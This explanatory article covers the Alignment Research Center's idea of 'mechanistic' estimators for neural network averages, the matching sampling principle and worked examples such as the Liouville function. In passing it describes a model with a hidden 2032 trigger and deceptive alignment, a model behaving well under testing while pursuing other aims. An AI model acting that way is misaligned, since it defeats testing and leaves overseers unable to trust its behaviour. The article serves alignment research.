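# What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network: judging cases without a formal definition

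## Two ways to know how a network behaves

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network uses the network's internal structure to explain what it does, rather than recording how it has behaved in tests. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, want such explanations because a system may pass every test and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, uses "mechanistic" in its own, demanding sense. The explanation must support predictions that follow from the network's structure, without assuming at any step that the tested inputs are typical of the rest. ARC has no formal definition of the word, and its researchers decide case by case what qualifies.

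### A network and its average output

A neural network is a function. Numbers go in, the network performs arithmetic on them, and numbers come out. The weights, which are themselves numbers, fix the arithmetic. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest designs, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear "activation function" to every resulting number. With two hidden layers the whole network is

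M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where x is the input, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices and φ is the activation function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, experimented on networks with up to 256 units in each layer. With four hidden layers, such a network has five matrices of 65,536 weights each, or about 328,000 weights in all. Large language models have many billions. A training algorithm sets these weights by small adjustments, and since no programmer chose them, no programmer can say offhand what they do.

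Many questions about a network are about the average of some quantity, measured on each output, over a distribution of inputs (a rule for how likely each input is). If the quantity is the network's error, the average is its expected loss. If the quantity is 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, the average is the probability of catastrophe. ARC calls an algorithm an "estimator" if it takes a description of a computation, such as a network's weights, and estimates such an average.

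The usual way to get the estimate is sampling, also called Monte Carlo, which means drawing N inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the outputs. The procedure is the same whatever the network contains. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, equals the variance of a single output divided by N. If that variance is 1, getting the typical error down to 0.01 takes 10,000 runs, and 0.001 takes a million.

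A network with a single weight illustrates the alternative to sampling. Let its output be max(2x, 0), where x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ten thousand random runs will give an average near 0.80, with a typical error of about 0.01. Calculus gives the mean as 2/√(2π), or about 0.798, where the 2 in the numerator is the weight. Wu and colleagues compare this to the choice between estimating a definite integral from random points and evaluating its closed form. The exact calculation is normally infeasible for larger networks, so they approximate it. They start from the known distribution of inputs and use the weights to work out roughly how the activations vary at each layer, up to the output, without running any inputs through the network. For sufficiently wide MLPs with random weights, this method reached a given accuracy with substantially less computation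 than sampling.

The calculation is much harder for trained networks, because it must account for the structure that training puts into the weights. Paul Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6. Researchers can measure how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but they cannot derive that rate from how the model works. Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the organisation roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's own labour obsolete.

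The reason to attempt the harder route is safety. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Jacob Hilton (2025) says that a billion runs may never produce a catastrophe rarer than one in a billion, yet a change in the inputs can make it far more likely. His example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. An analysis of the weights might find that branch without needing an input that triggers it.

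### Inductive and deductive estimates

ARC separates the two routes with two familiar terms, used in a slightly unusual way. One is "inductive." An inductive step extends a finding from examined cases to unexamined ones without identifying why it should hold there. Sampling depends on such a step. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, an observer infers that something about the circuit makes it output 1 nearly always, and expects another 1 next time, without having learned what that something is.

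A deductive estimate starts from the definition of the computation and works out its consequences. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explain how this differs from sampling by analogy with cause and effect. The structure of a circuit is like a cause, and its outputs on particular inputs are like effects. Deduction reasons from the structure to the outputs, while sampling starts with the outputs and infers back to some unspecified cause. They also observe that the Monte Carlo estimate would be the same if the circuit were cryptographically obfuscated so that nobody could understand how it works, which means the estimate doesn't depend on knowledge of the structure.

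The two kinds of reasoning can draw different conclusions from the same data. Christiano and colleagues imagine a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms. Someone computes a thousand of them, chosen at random, and finds that every one equals 7. An inductive reasoner estimates the total at 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A deductive reasoner corrects the guesses for only those thousand terms, so if the default guess for each term was zero, the deductive estimate is 7,000.

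That seems unreasonable, and if all the terms really are 7, the deductive reasoner is very wrong until someone supplies the reason. So an estimate can be "deductive" in ARC's sense without being reliable. Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand agreeing samples are more convincing than a heuristic argument, which may have overlooked something important. They want the deductive estimate because it shows why the average has the value it does. Running the circuit on a fixed but random-looking list of inputs involves no chance, yet it reveals no more about the circuit than ordinary sampling would, so randomness is not what they object to.

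Strict proof would rarely be practical for a network, since the exact calculation takes too much computation. ARC's deductive estimates fill the gaps with a default guess called the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as independent until someone points out a reason to think otherwise. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. Number theorists already reasoned this way to estimate how many twin primes there are, and Christiano and colleagues set out to formalise the practice.

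A small example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman and colleagues. Take three input bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the circuit

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If we presume independence, each bracket is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the whole circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The last multiplication is wrong because both brackets contain x₂. Once the left bracket is 1, the right one needs only x₃ to be 1, which has probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. Someone who notices the shared bit can correct the estimate to 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Both estimates, including the wrong one, are deductive in ARC's sense, because neither came from watching the circuit run.

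Where independence does hold, multiplying probabilities can require far fewer samples than estimating the result directly. Neyman and colleagues suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ samples to find directly.

### What ARC calls an explanation

The remark that both brackets contain x₂ is a small example of what ARC calls an explanation. ARC treats an explanation as a formal object, π, which is a string of advice about the structure of a computation. The estimator takes the network's weights, π and an error tolerance, and returns a number. Hilton says ARC's formal conjecture specifies no format for π beyond a string of bits; in a working algorithm it might be something like a matrix factorisation. Neyman and colleagues suggest that π could tell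 an estimator which correlations to track when it doesn't have time to track them all.

A person doesn't need to be able to understand π. Neyman and colleagues let its length grow in proportion to the number of weights, so the explanation of a network with billions of weights could contain billions of numbers. They expect that it "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC hopes for a complete explanation that only an algorithm will use, whereas most other research on interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, aims for a partial one that a person can understand.

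Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for π, which he calls an explanation only because it makes deductive estimates possible. This definition is useful in practice because we can grade an explanation by the accuracy of the estimates it supports. But the definition is only as clear as the word "deductive".

### A word with several meanings

"Mechanistic" had a tangled history before ARC adopted it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to the researcher Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020. Olah wanted to set the analysis of circuits inside image-recognition networks apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses that have grown up since:

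| Use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate representations |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, above all on language models |

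The cultural uses sort research by community or field, so they don't help a reader judge a particular explanation. The broad technical use includes too much for the purposes of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a researcher records two neurons on 100 inputs, finds that their activations rise and fall together, and concludes that they are correlated in general. The researcher has described the model's internals, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 ARC post by Michael Winer, lists this inference among those that ARC rules out.

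The narrow technical use of "mechanistic" is the closest to ARC's. Wu and colleagues say they call their methods mechanistic because they reason about a network's mechanisms, much as mechanistic interpretability does. But the narrow technical use is about the causes an explanation describes, while ARC's is about how someone reached the conclusion. Much of the wider field also uses the word for causal explanations, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) show.

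Readers also cannot look up a formal definition of "mechanistic" in this sense. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they could not formally define the deductive estimators they were looking for. They usually described these estimators as "heuristic", a word ARC has since replaced with "mechanistic". In 2025, Neyman and colleagues wrote, "We do not have a formal definition", and added that ARC's opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. In the 2026 post, Winer warns readers that they will finish it without a complete sense of the concept.

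The fullest admission that ARC had no formal definition of "mechanistic" came in Hilton's talk on 28 October 2025. An audience member asked whether estimating something mechanistically meant having no access to samples at all, and Hilton answered that the word roughly meant deductive reasoning without sampling. When pressed, he said that very few edge cases remained and that ARC could judge most examples with relative confidence, but that it could not yet state a definition so that "anyone else can check" it. He said a formal definition would make ARC's work much easier, though the project might succeed without one.

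Confident verdicts from people who use a word every day are some evidence that it has a stable meaning. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had independently reached the same verdicts, and ARC itself counted the edge cases. The lack of a definition also affects ARC's mathematics, because its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, includes "mechanistic" among the conditions an estimator must meet. Instead of a definition, Hilton offered the question that ARC's researchers ask of each candidate: "did it reason inductively?"

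## The conjecture that needs the definition

The matching sampling principle is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjecture that, for any computation, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time, if it has suitable advice about the computation's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states several versions of the conjecture, all of which rely on the undefined word "mechanistic".

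### Three conditions on an estimator

Neyman and colleagues start with a simple version of the conjecture, which they later correct. A network M_θ takes a string x of n bits and returns a number. M is the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), and θ is the list of parameters, mainly the weights. The goal is to estimate the network's average output, E[M_θ(x)], when all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. To represent realistic inputs, M_θ can include a generator that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals and passes them to a classifier.

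In this version, for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, and for every θ there is an advice string π, such that for every tolerance ε greater than zero:

1. G_M(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. Its squared error, (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])², is at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

Time(M_θ) is the time that one run of the network takes, and Var is the variance of the output across inputs. The O means "up to a constant factor". The length of the advice, |π|, can be at most O(|θ|), where |θ| is the length of the parameter list. The order of the clauses means that a single estimator has to serve every network with the same architecture, while each network gets its own advice, which has to work at every tolerance.

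ARC limits the length of the advice partly because it hopes to learn the advice during training, and a longer string would slow that learning down. Neyman and colleagues also doubt that an object could have much more structure than its own size, which they say would be an "outrageous coincidence".

For example, if a circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the other half, its variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the first two conditions allow the estimator to take as long as 1/ε² = 10,000 runs of the circuit, up to a constant factor. Its squared error can be at most 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, which is an error of 0.005. Halving ε to 0.005 halves the permitted error and quadruples the permitted time.

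### Why the third condition carries the weight

Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, on average over its draws. If we run the same circuit on 10,000 random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is 0.25/10,000, exactly the 0.000025 allowed. The same holds for any network and any tolerance, because 1/ε² samples give an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. Sampling needs no advice to achieve this. So without the third condition, the conjecture would be little more than a textbook fact about averages.

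Requiring a guarantee that doesn't depend on luck would not exclude sampling. An unlucky batch of samples will miss the target, but the average over all possible batches meets the bound, so at least one batch must meet it too. An algorithm that always ran the circuit on that batch would satisfy both numerical conditions, and only the word "mechanistic" would exclude it.

### Advice that contains the answer

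Neyman and colleagues themselves point out another flaw in the simple version, which is that it allows π to be the answer. If a circuit's average output is 0.49, the advice can be the number 0.49, and the estimator can copy it to give an instant, exact estimate. Computing that number might have taken longer than the age of the universe, but the conjecture requires only that a suitable π exist.

Their remedy rests on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it. They give the network a second input, a context c, so that it computes M_θ(c, x). The advice is fixed before c is drawn at random, and the estimator must then estimate the average over x for that particular c. The accuracy condition becomes

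E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where the subscripts show which input each average or variance runs over. In a game of chess between two programs, for instance, c could be the starting position and x the random bits that settle the programs' choices. Advice that contained the answers would need one for every position. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ separate averages, and a network with 328,000 weights allows advice of only some modest multiple of that length.

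The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, but not in every context. If c could be any computer program, and the network's job were to run that program on x, then an estimator that was accurate for every c would have to predict even the least predictable program. The advice wouldn't help, because it comes before the program is known.

ARC endorses this version and calls it the "mainline" statement. The repair doesn't help much when the context is small. A context of three bits has only eight settings, and the advice for most networks has room for all eight averages. The repair also doesn't rule out sampling, which can meet the bound for any context by drawing 1/ε² fresh values of x. Both numerical conditions therefore still allow the method that ARC wants to exclude. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check that its advice is true, which causes problems in some of the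 harder cases.

### Explanations built during training

The mainline statement guarantees that good advice exists but not that anyone can find it, so Neyman and colleagues offer a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits, s, into parameters θ. The bits determine the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They conjecture that for every such T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same s into advice π and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator's error must then match that of sampling, on average over both s and c. In effect, E runs alongside training and adds to the explanation as structure appears in the weights.

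If E takes as much computation as T, producing a model with its explanation takes twice as much computation as producing the model alone. Neyman and colleagues consider that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The mainline statement is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can output the most awkward parameters and E can output the most helpful advice.

One reason to watch a network's training instead of studying the finished network is that the finished weights could be obfuscated. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone did this to a network's weights, no feasible analysis of the weights would recover the structure, but the training process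 might still reveal it.

Winer also gives an average-case version, which requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling over random instances of an architecture. It corresponds to leaving θ empty and letting c be the network's weights, so there is no advice. ARC's proofs for wide random networks concern this version. At the other extreme, Neyman and colleagues consider a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and let θ be the program. They stop every program after a million steps so that running time isn't an issue. An estimator that worked for this architecture would settle the mainline conjecture for all others, since any network can be rewritten as a program of nearly the same length.

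Another variant avoids ε by defining a new network that runs the old one on m separate inputs and returns the average of the outputs. Its variance is 1/m times the original variance, so an estimator that matches a single run of the new network does as well as m samples of the old one. The argument is not quite complete, because the same estimator has to work for every m. The new network could also replace the simple average with any sampling scheme that is right on average, and a mechanistic estimator would have to match that too. Hilton confirms that the strongest forms of the conjecture require beating every sampling method, including importance sampling, which draws rare but important inputs more often and then corrects for doing so.

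### Why ARC believes it

Neyman and colleagues explain their intuition with a circuit that has 100 input bits and one output bit. A rough calculation that assumes independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.5. A gap of 0.01 is far too large to be chance, so the circuit must have structure that explains it. Sampling can detect the gap with about 10,000 runs. The question is how a mechanistic estimator could do as well.

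Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, as both brackets did in the three-bit circuit. Advice that records the overlap lets the estimator correct its figure without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. Ten bits have 1,024 settings, and the average of 1,024 coin flips typically misses 0.5 by about 0.016, so 0.49 would not be unusual. The advice should then record that the other 90 bits make no difference and leave out the 49%, because no structure explains that number. The estimator can get the exact average by running the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings, which is about a tenth of the runs needed to detect the gap by sampling.

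The advantage is smaller when time is short. With only 512 runs, the estimator checks half of the settings and counts each of the others as 0.5. If the outputs behave like fair coin flips, its mean squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. This is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. The idea behind it, as Wu and colleagues put it, is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing carefully what to check. Neyman and colleagues hope that an estimator able to match sampling everywhere will beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure.

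The claim that a gap like 0.01 must have a reason is an instance of the no-coincidence principle, named by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls the principle "profound, but also informal" and proposes a formal conjecture for a restricted setting. One of its examples is Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument that explains this apparently outrageous coincidence. The proof that ARC cites depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, so the explanation doesn't require an unconditional proof.

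The evidence for the principle is mostly historical. In *returning to arc*, Christiano describes simulated billiard balls that favour one side of the table, and a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when it was expected to succeed 1% of the time. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it approximately. That is a good record, but it comes from phenomena simple enough for people to study by hand. ARC hypothesizes that trained networks differ from these phenomena only in being far more complex.

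A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. Winer observes that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. If only one string in a million has some easily stated property, a program can identify such a string by its place in the list of strings that have the property, which saves about 20 bits. However, the short program might take impossibly long to run, and then it wouldn't help an estimator with limited compute. Winer suspects that the right notion of structure involves short programs that also run quickly. But ARC has yet to find a non-trivial, fully understood example of turning structure into advice, and Winer says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

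Experiments on language models have not supported the conjecture so far. Hilton describes tests on small transformers of one to four layers; transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word, using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used the model's internals was more accurate than naive sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Hilton doesn't claim that the principle has been demonstrated in realistic transformers, and ARC went back to simpler networks to look for better algorithms.

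### A bold claim and its odds

Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold and illustrate it with chess. The obvious way to find how often one chess-playing network beats another is to have them play. Getting the win rate to within about one percentage point can take 2,500 games. If the conjecture is right, an estimator could do as well without any games being played, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the two networks' strategies.

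Christiano accepts this consequence in the comments on *returning to arc*, and expects the mechanistic prediction to take strictly less computation than playing the games. The prediction would need an explanation of both players. Christiano thinks explaining a chess network would be about as hard as explaining a large language model, apart from some difficulties with unknown input distributions. The explanation should give a lower estimate of the chance of winning in positions where a network has stopped trying to win, though it would not teach a person chess.

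In the post itself, published in August 2026, Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation for a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found both phenomena and their explanations by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, can find both too. Christiano rates the second bet as "less than 50-50". The two bets correspond roughly to the mainline and "train and explain" versions of the principle.

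The overall figure of about 10% is lower still, because ARC's most ambitious goals go beyond the two bets. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano admits that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. But he sees a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

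### What a definition would have to do

A definition of "mechanistic" would have to apply to algorithms, because a sampler and a mechanistic estimator can return the same number. For the circuit that depends on ten bits, both may return 0.49, and they may even do the same arithmetic. The sampler might pick 1,024 inputs that happen to cover every setting of the first ten bits, average the outputs, and assume that the remaining inputs are similar. The mechanistic estimator might run the circuit on the same inputs because the advice shows that no other bits matter. So the definition also has to cover the advice and how the algorithm uses it.

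A formal definition would also have to exclude indirect sampling. Winer imagines deriving an object from a network by purely mechanistic steps, running that object on 100 samples, and taking the sample average as its true average. ARC forbids this just as it forbids sampling the network directly. Banning random numbers would still allow averaging over a fixed batch of inputs, and it would rule out mechanistic estimators that choose at random which parts of a system to examine closely, which Winer allows.

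The principle covers every architecture, and nobody has a method yet for most of them, so a list of approved methods would be easy to check but incomplete. Cumulant propagation, the layer-by-layer method for wide random networks, keeps only certain summary statistics of each layer. Neyman and colleagues don't expect it to work on a two-layer network with a trained second layer, because the statistics it leaves out may be the largest ones. They have been developing a different method for that case, which takes large arrays of numbers as advice and would have been missing from a list drawn up before they began.

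Allowing for methods that nobody has invented matters even more for disproving the conjecture. A researcher can confirm it for one architecture by producing a single estimator that works and persuading others that it is mechanistic. Refuting it would require showing that every mechanistic estimator fails, including the unknown ones, which is impossible without settling which estimators count as mechanistic. At present, when an estimator still does worse than sampling after being given advice, Neyman and colleagues conclude that the advice did not fully explain the structure. They may be right, but they could draw the same conclusion after any failure.

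People outside ARC would need to be able to apply the definition and reach the same verdicts, because Winer wants to hand out pieces of the research to academics in other fields. One might extend the work on MLPs to transformers while another studies Turing machines. These researchers could measure an algorithm's speed and accuracy themselves, but they would have no written rule for deciding whether it was mechanistic.

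ARC has chosen to proceed without such a rule. Neyman and colleagues call the mainline statement "formal enough to guide our research". It gives ARC a benchmark it lacked before, because researchers can use experiments or proofs to check whether a method performs at least as well as sampling. The remaining condition can be left to judgement as long as the same people invent the estimators and decide whether they count.

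## The working test: did the reasoning generalise from cases it had seen?

Hilton says ARC's researchers judge whether a method is inductive by asking whether it relies on assuming "unknown hidden reasons" or identifies the reasons. A method may still apply a finding from one example to another if it identifies why the finding should carry over.

Gabriel Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), written mostly at ARC, illustrates inductive and deductive reasoning with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and anyone who believes it because of those checks is reasoning inductively. Deductive arguments for it start from how densely the primes are spread. Proof by mathematical induction counts as deductive despite its name, because it includes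 a proof that each case leads to the next.

Wu adds that some heuristic reasoning may be neither deductive nor inductive. ARC's test only checks for induction, so an argument of this third kind would pass.

### Winer's rule

Winer, in the 2026 post for ARC, states the test as a rule: never assume that input-output behaviour you haven't seen looks like the behaviour you have seen, "for any object". Winer then lists four inferences that the rule forbids:

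- A model's loss was low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- Neuron A in layer 6 and neuron B in layer 8 were correlated on 100 inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- A researcher calculates a representation of the activations in layer 4 mechanistically and draws 100 samples from it. A and B are correlated on those samples, so they are correlated in general.
- A researcher derives a very complicated object from the model by mechanistic steps and gives it 100 samples. The average over those samples is the object's true average.

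The first inference is ordinary testing. The others are included because a method can avoid testing the whole network and still depend on samples somewhere inside it. In the layer 4 example, nobody runs a real input through the network, and the calculation up to layer 4 may be entirely deductive, but the conclusion about A and B still depends on 100 samples being typical.

The ban on sampling derived objects closes an even simpler loophole. If the rule covered only the original network, a researcher could copy its weights into a new program without any induction, sample the copy, and call the result mechanistic.

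Winer wants the rule this broad because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. A model that can mislead people through its outputs might also contain parts that look harmless on the samples someone happens to try.

### The test in five steps

ARC has not published the test as a procedure, but its rule and examples suggest one:

1. Name the quantity that the method estimates and the full set of cases it covers.
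2. List everything that the method ran or measured.
3. Work out how much each measured case changed the estimate for the unmeasured ones.
4. Wherever there was such a change, look for the reason. A fact about the structure of the computation counts. The size or randomness of the sample does not.
5. Repeat these steps for every internal component that the method examined and every object that it constructed.

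When the quantity is an average, the third step is simple arithmetic. Suppose the average covers M cases, and the method starts with a default guess of d for each. It then measures one case and finds the value v. Correcting that case alone changes the average by (v − d)/M. If the average changes by any other amount, the method has also changed its estimate for cases it didn't measure. Sampling routinely does this by dividing the total of m measured values by m instead of M, so each measured case counts as M/m cases.

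The default is also a guess about unmeasured cases, but it doesn't break the rule if it comes from the structure or was presumed in advance. Someone who chose 1 as the default only after seeing a run of 1s would be generalising from the sample.

### A hundred inputs that all return 1

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman and colleagues give an example where the two kinds of estimate differ as much as possible. A function takes n bits and returns a number. The estimator's only advice is a simple heuristic argument, which suggests that the average output is 0 and reveals nothing else about the function. The estimator runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time.

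Suppose 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs are checked and each returns 1. A sampling estimator then estimates the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. It replaces the default value of 0 with 1 for the 100 checked inputs and leaves the rest at 0, because the checks give no reason to change them. The sampling estimator changes the value for all the other inputs too, although nothing in the checks explains why they should also return 1.

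If the function really does return 1 every time, the mechanistic estimate is wrong by almost 1 until someone supplies the reason.

Different advice would justify different estimates from the same 100 runs. The table is for n = 100 and a default of 0, assuming that no two runs had the same first ten bits.

| Basis for the estimate | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The default, corrected for the 100 inputs | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | Passes |
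| Advice that only the first ten bits affect the output | 100/1,024, or about 0.098 | Passes |
| Advice that the output is always "x₁ OR NOT x₁" | 1 | Passes |
| An assumption that the 100 runs are typical | 1 | Fails |

With the advice that the output depends only on the first ten bits, each run settles the output for all 2⁹⁰ inputs that share those bits. Using one run to estimate the unmeasured inputs is allowed because the advice explains why their outputs must be the same. With the OR formula, the estimator didn't need the 100 runs at all.

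### The Liouville function

Winer's worked example comes from number theory. The Liouville function, λ(i), is +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, with repeated factors counted each time. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, λ(12) is −1. The task is to estimate the average

S = (1/2³⁰) × [λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)],

which covers about 1.07 billion numbers. S is positive if more of them have an even number of prime factors than an odd number, and negative if fewer do.

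Both estimators evaluate λ at m of these numbers and add up the results. The sampling estimator divides the total by m, and the mechanistic one divides it by 2³⁰. For the numbers 1 to 8, the values are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2. The sampling estimate is therefore −0.25, and the mechanistic estimate is about −0.000000002.

Winer derives the mechanistic estimate from two presumptions. One is that λ is +1 about half the time, so the default estimate of its value at any number is 0. The other is that its values at different numbers are "subjectively" uncorrelated. The word "subjectively" is needed because λ(i) isn't random. A subjective probability is the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who might put a 50% chance on the trillionth digit of π being even. If the gambler sees no connection between two values of λ, learning one doesn't change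 the bet on the other.

Each value the estimator checks should therefore change S by 1/2³⁰, up or down. Winer's post gives half that amount for a value of −1. That is the right change for (1 + S)/2, the fraction of numbers with an even number of prime factors, but not for S.

In this example the mechanistic estimate is also likely to be much more accurate. If the values behaved like independent coin flips, S would typically be about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, away from zero. The mechanistic estimate stays very close to zero, so it would miss by about that much. An average of 1,000 randomly chosen values would typically miss by about 0.03, roughly a thousand times as much.

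Winer links the example to another property of mechanistic methods, which is that they break a frightening object into pieces that can't combine to produce the feared result. Simple pieces must also be independent, as Winer presumes the terms of the Liouville sum are. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, but a researcher who checked a network one neuron at a time would miss deception that depends on how the neurons interact. Winer suspects that this property is much weaker than the rule against generalising.

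### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

In a footnote, Winer says that the presumption of independence is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later, after several separately written checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also recompiled all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, without errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues had posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

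But the theorem doesn't make the values of λ independent. It limits the size of their sum. For every δ greater than zero, there is a constant C such that

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ C × N^(1/2 + δ)

for every N. A sum of N coin flips typically has a size of about √N, so the bound shows that the Liouville sum grows hardly any faster than a sum of coin flips. This supports an estimate near zero when N is large, although without a value for C it gives no definite error for N = 2³⁰.

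A small sum doesn't imply independent terms. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, ... satisfies the same bound, since its running total never exceeds 1, yet anyone who sees one value can predict all the others.

Some values of λ are just as predictable from each other. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. If an estimator finds that λ(991,332,184) is −1, then λ(495,666,092) must be +1, and the two values cancel in the sum. Winer uses this finding as a hypothetical example, but says it shouldn't change the guess for any other number. An estimator that used the doubling rule would still be mechanistic, because it would have a reason to change its guess about the unchecked number.

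Winer allows for such failures. According to the post, if independence is false, there is a heuristic argument that would make the estimator work if given to it as advice. The doubling rule shows what that advice might do. Every odd number k starts a chain k, 2k, 4k and so on, up to 2³⁰. The signs of λ alternate along the chain, so its terms add up to zero if it has an even number of members and to λ(k) if it has an odd number. This reduces the sum from 1.07 billion terms to about 358 million.

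If we assume those remaining terms are independent, the typical size of S falls from about 0.000031 to about 0.000018. That assumption isn't strictly true either, because multiplying by 3, or any other prime, also reverses the sign.

### Random choices are allowed

A quicker check, from Neyman and colleagues, is whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. They call it "simple, though not entirely correct". It gives the right answer for covariance propagation and cumulant propagation, which do not run the network on any inputs and so have no observed outputs to generalise from.

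The Liouville example shows where the check goes wrong. Winer allows the mechanistic estimator to use m randomly chosen numbers, which could be the same ones the sampling estimator uses. Both would then evaluate λ at each number and differ only in whether they divide by m or by 2³⁰.

Sampling needs randomness because a random draw makes the chosen numbers likely to be representative, which justifies dividing by m. The mechanistic estimator doesn't need a representative set, so the numbers from 1 to m would work just as well.

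The quick check can also pass a method it should reject, such as averaging over a fixed batch of inputs. So a reader still has to work out how the measured cases affected the estimate for the unmeasured ones.

### A mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong

An estimate can pass the test even if the researcher has learned little about the network. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of very small trained networks, gives the example of a model that must choose between ten numbers. Before analysing the model, a researcher might estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC counts this as a mechanistic estimate, "but a very crude one".

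One network in the collection has 432 parameters and picks out the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of ten. It is right 95.3% of the time, so the 10% guess would be off by about 85 percentage points. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, but that estimate would fail the test. For this reason, ARC grades the accuracy of a mechanistic estimate separately.

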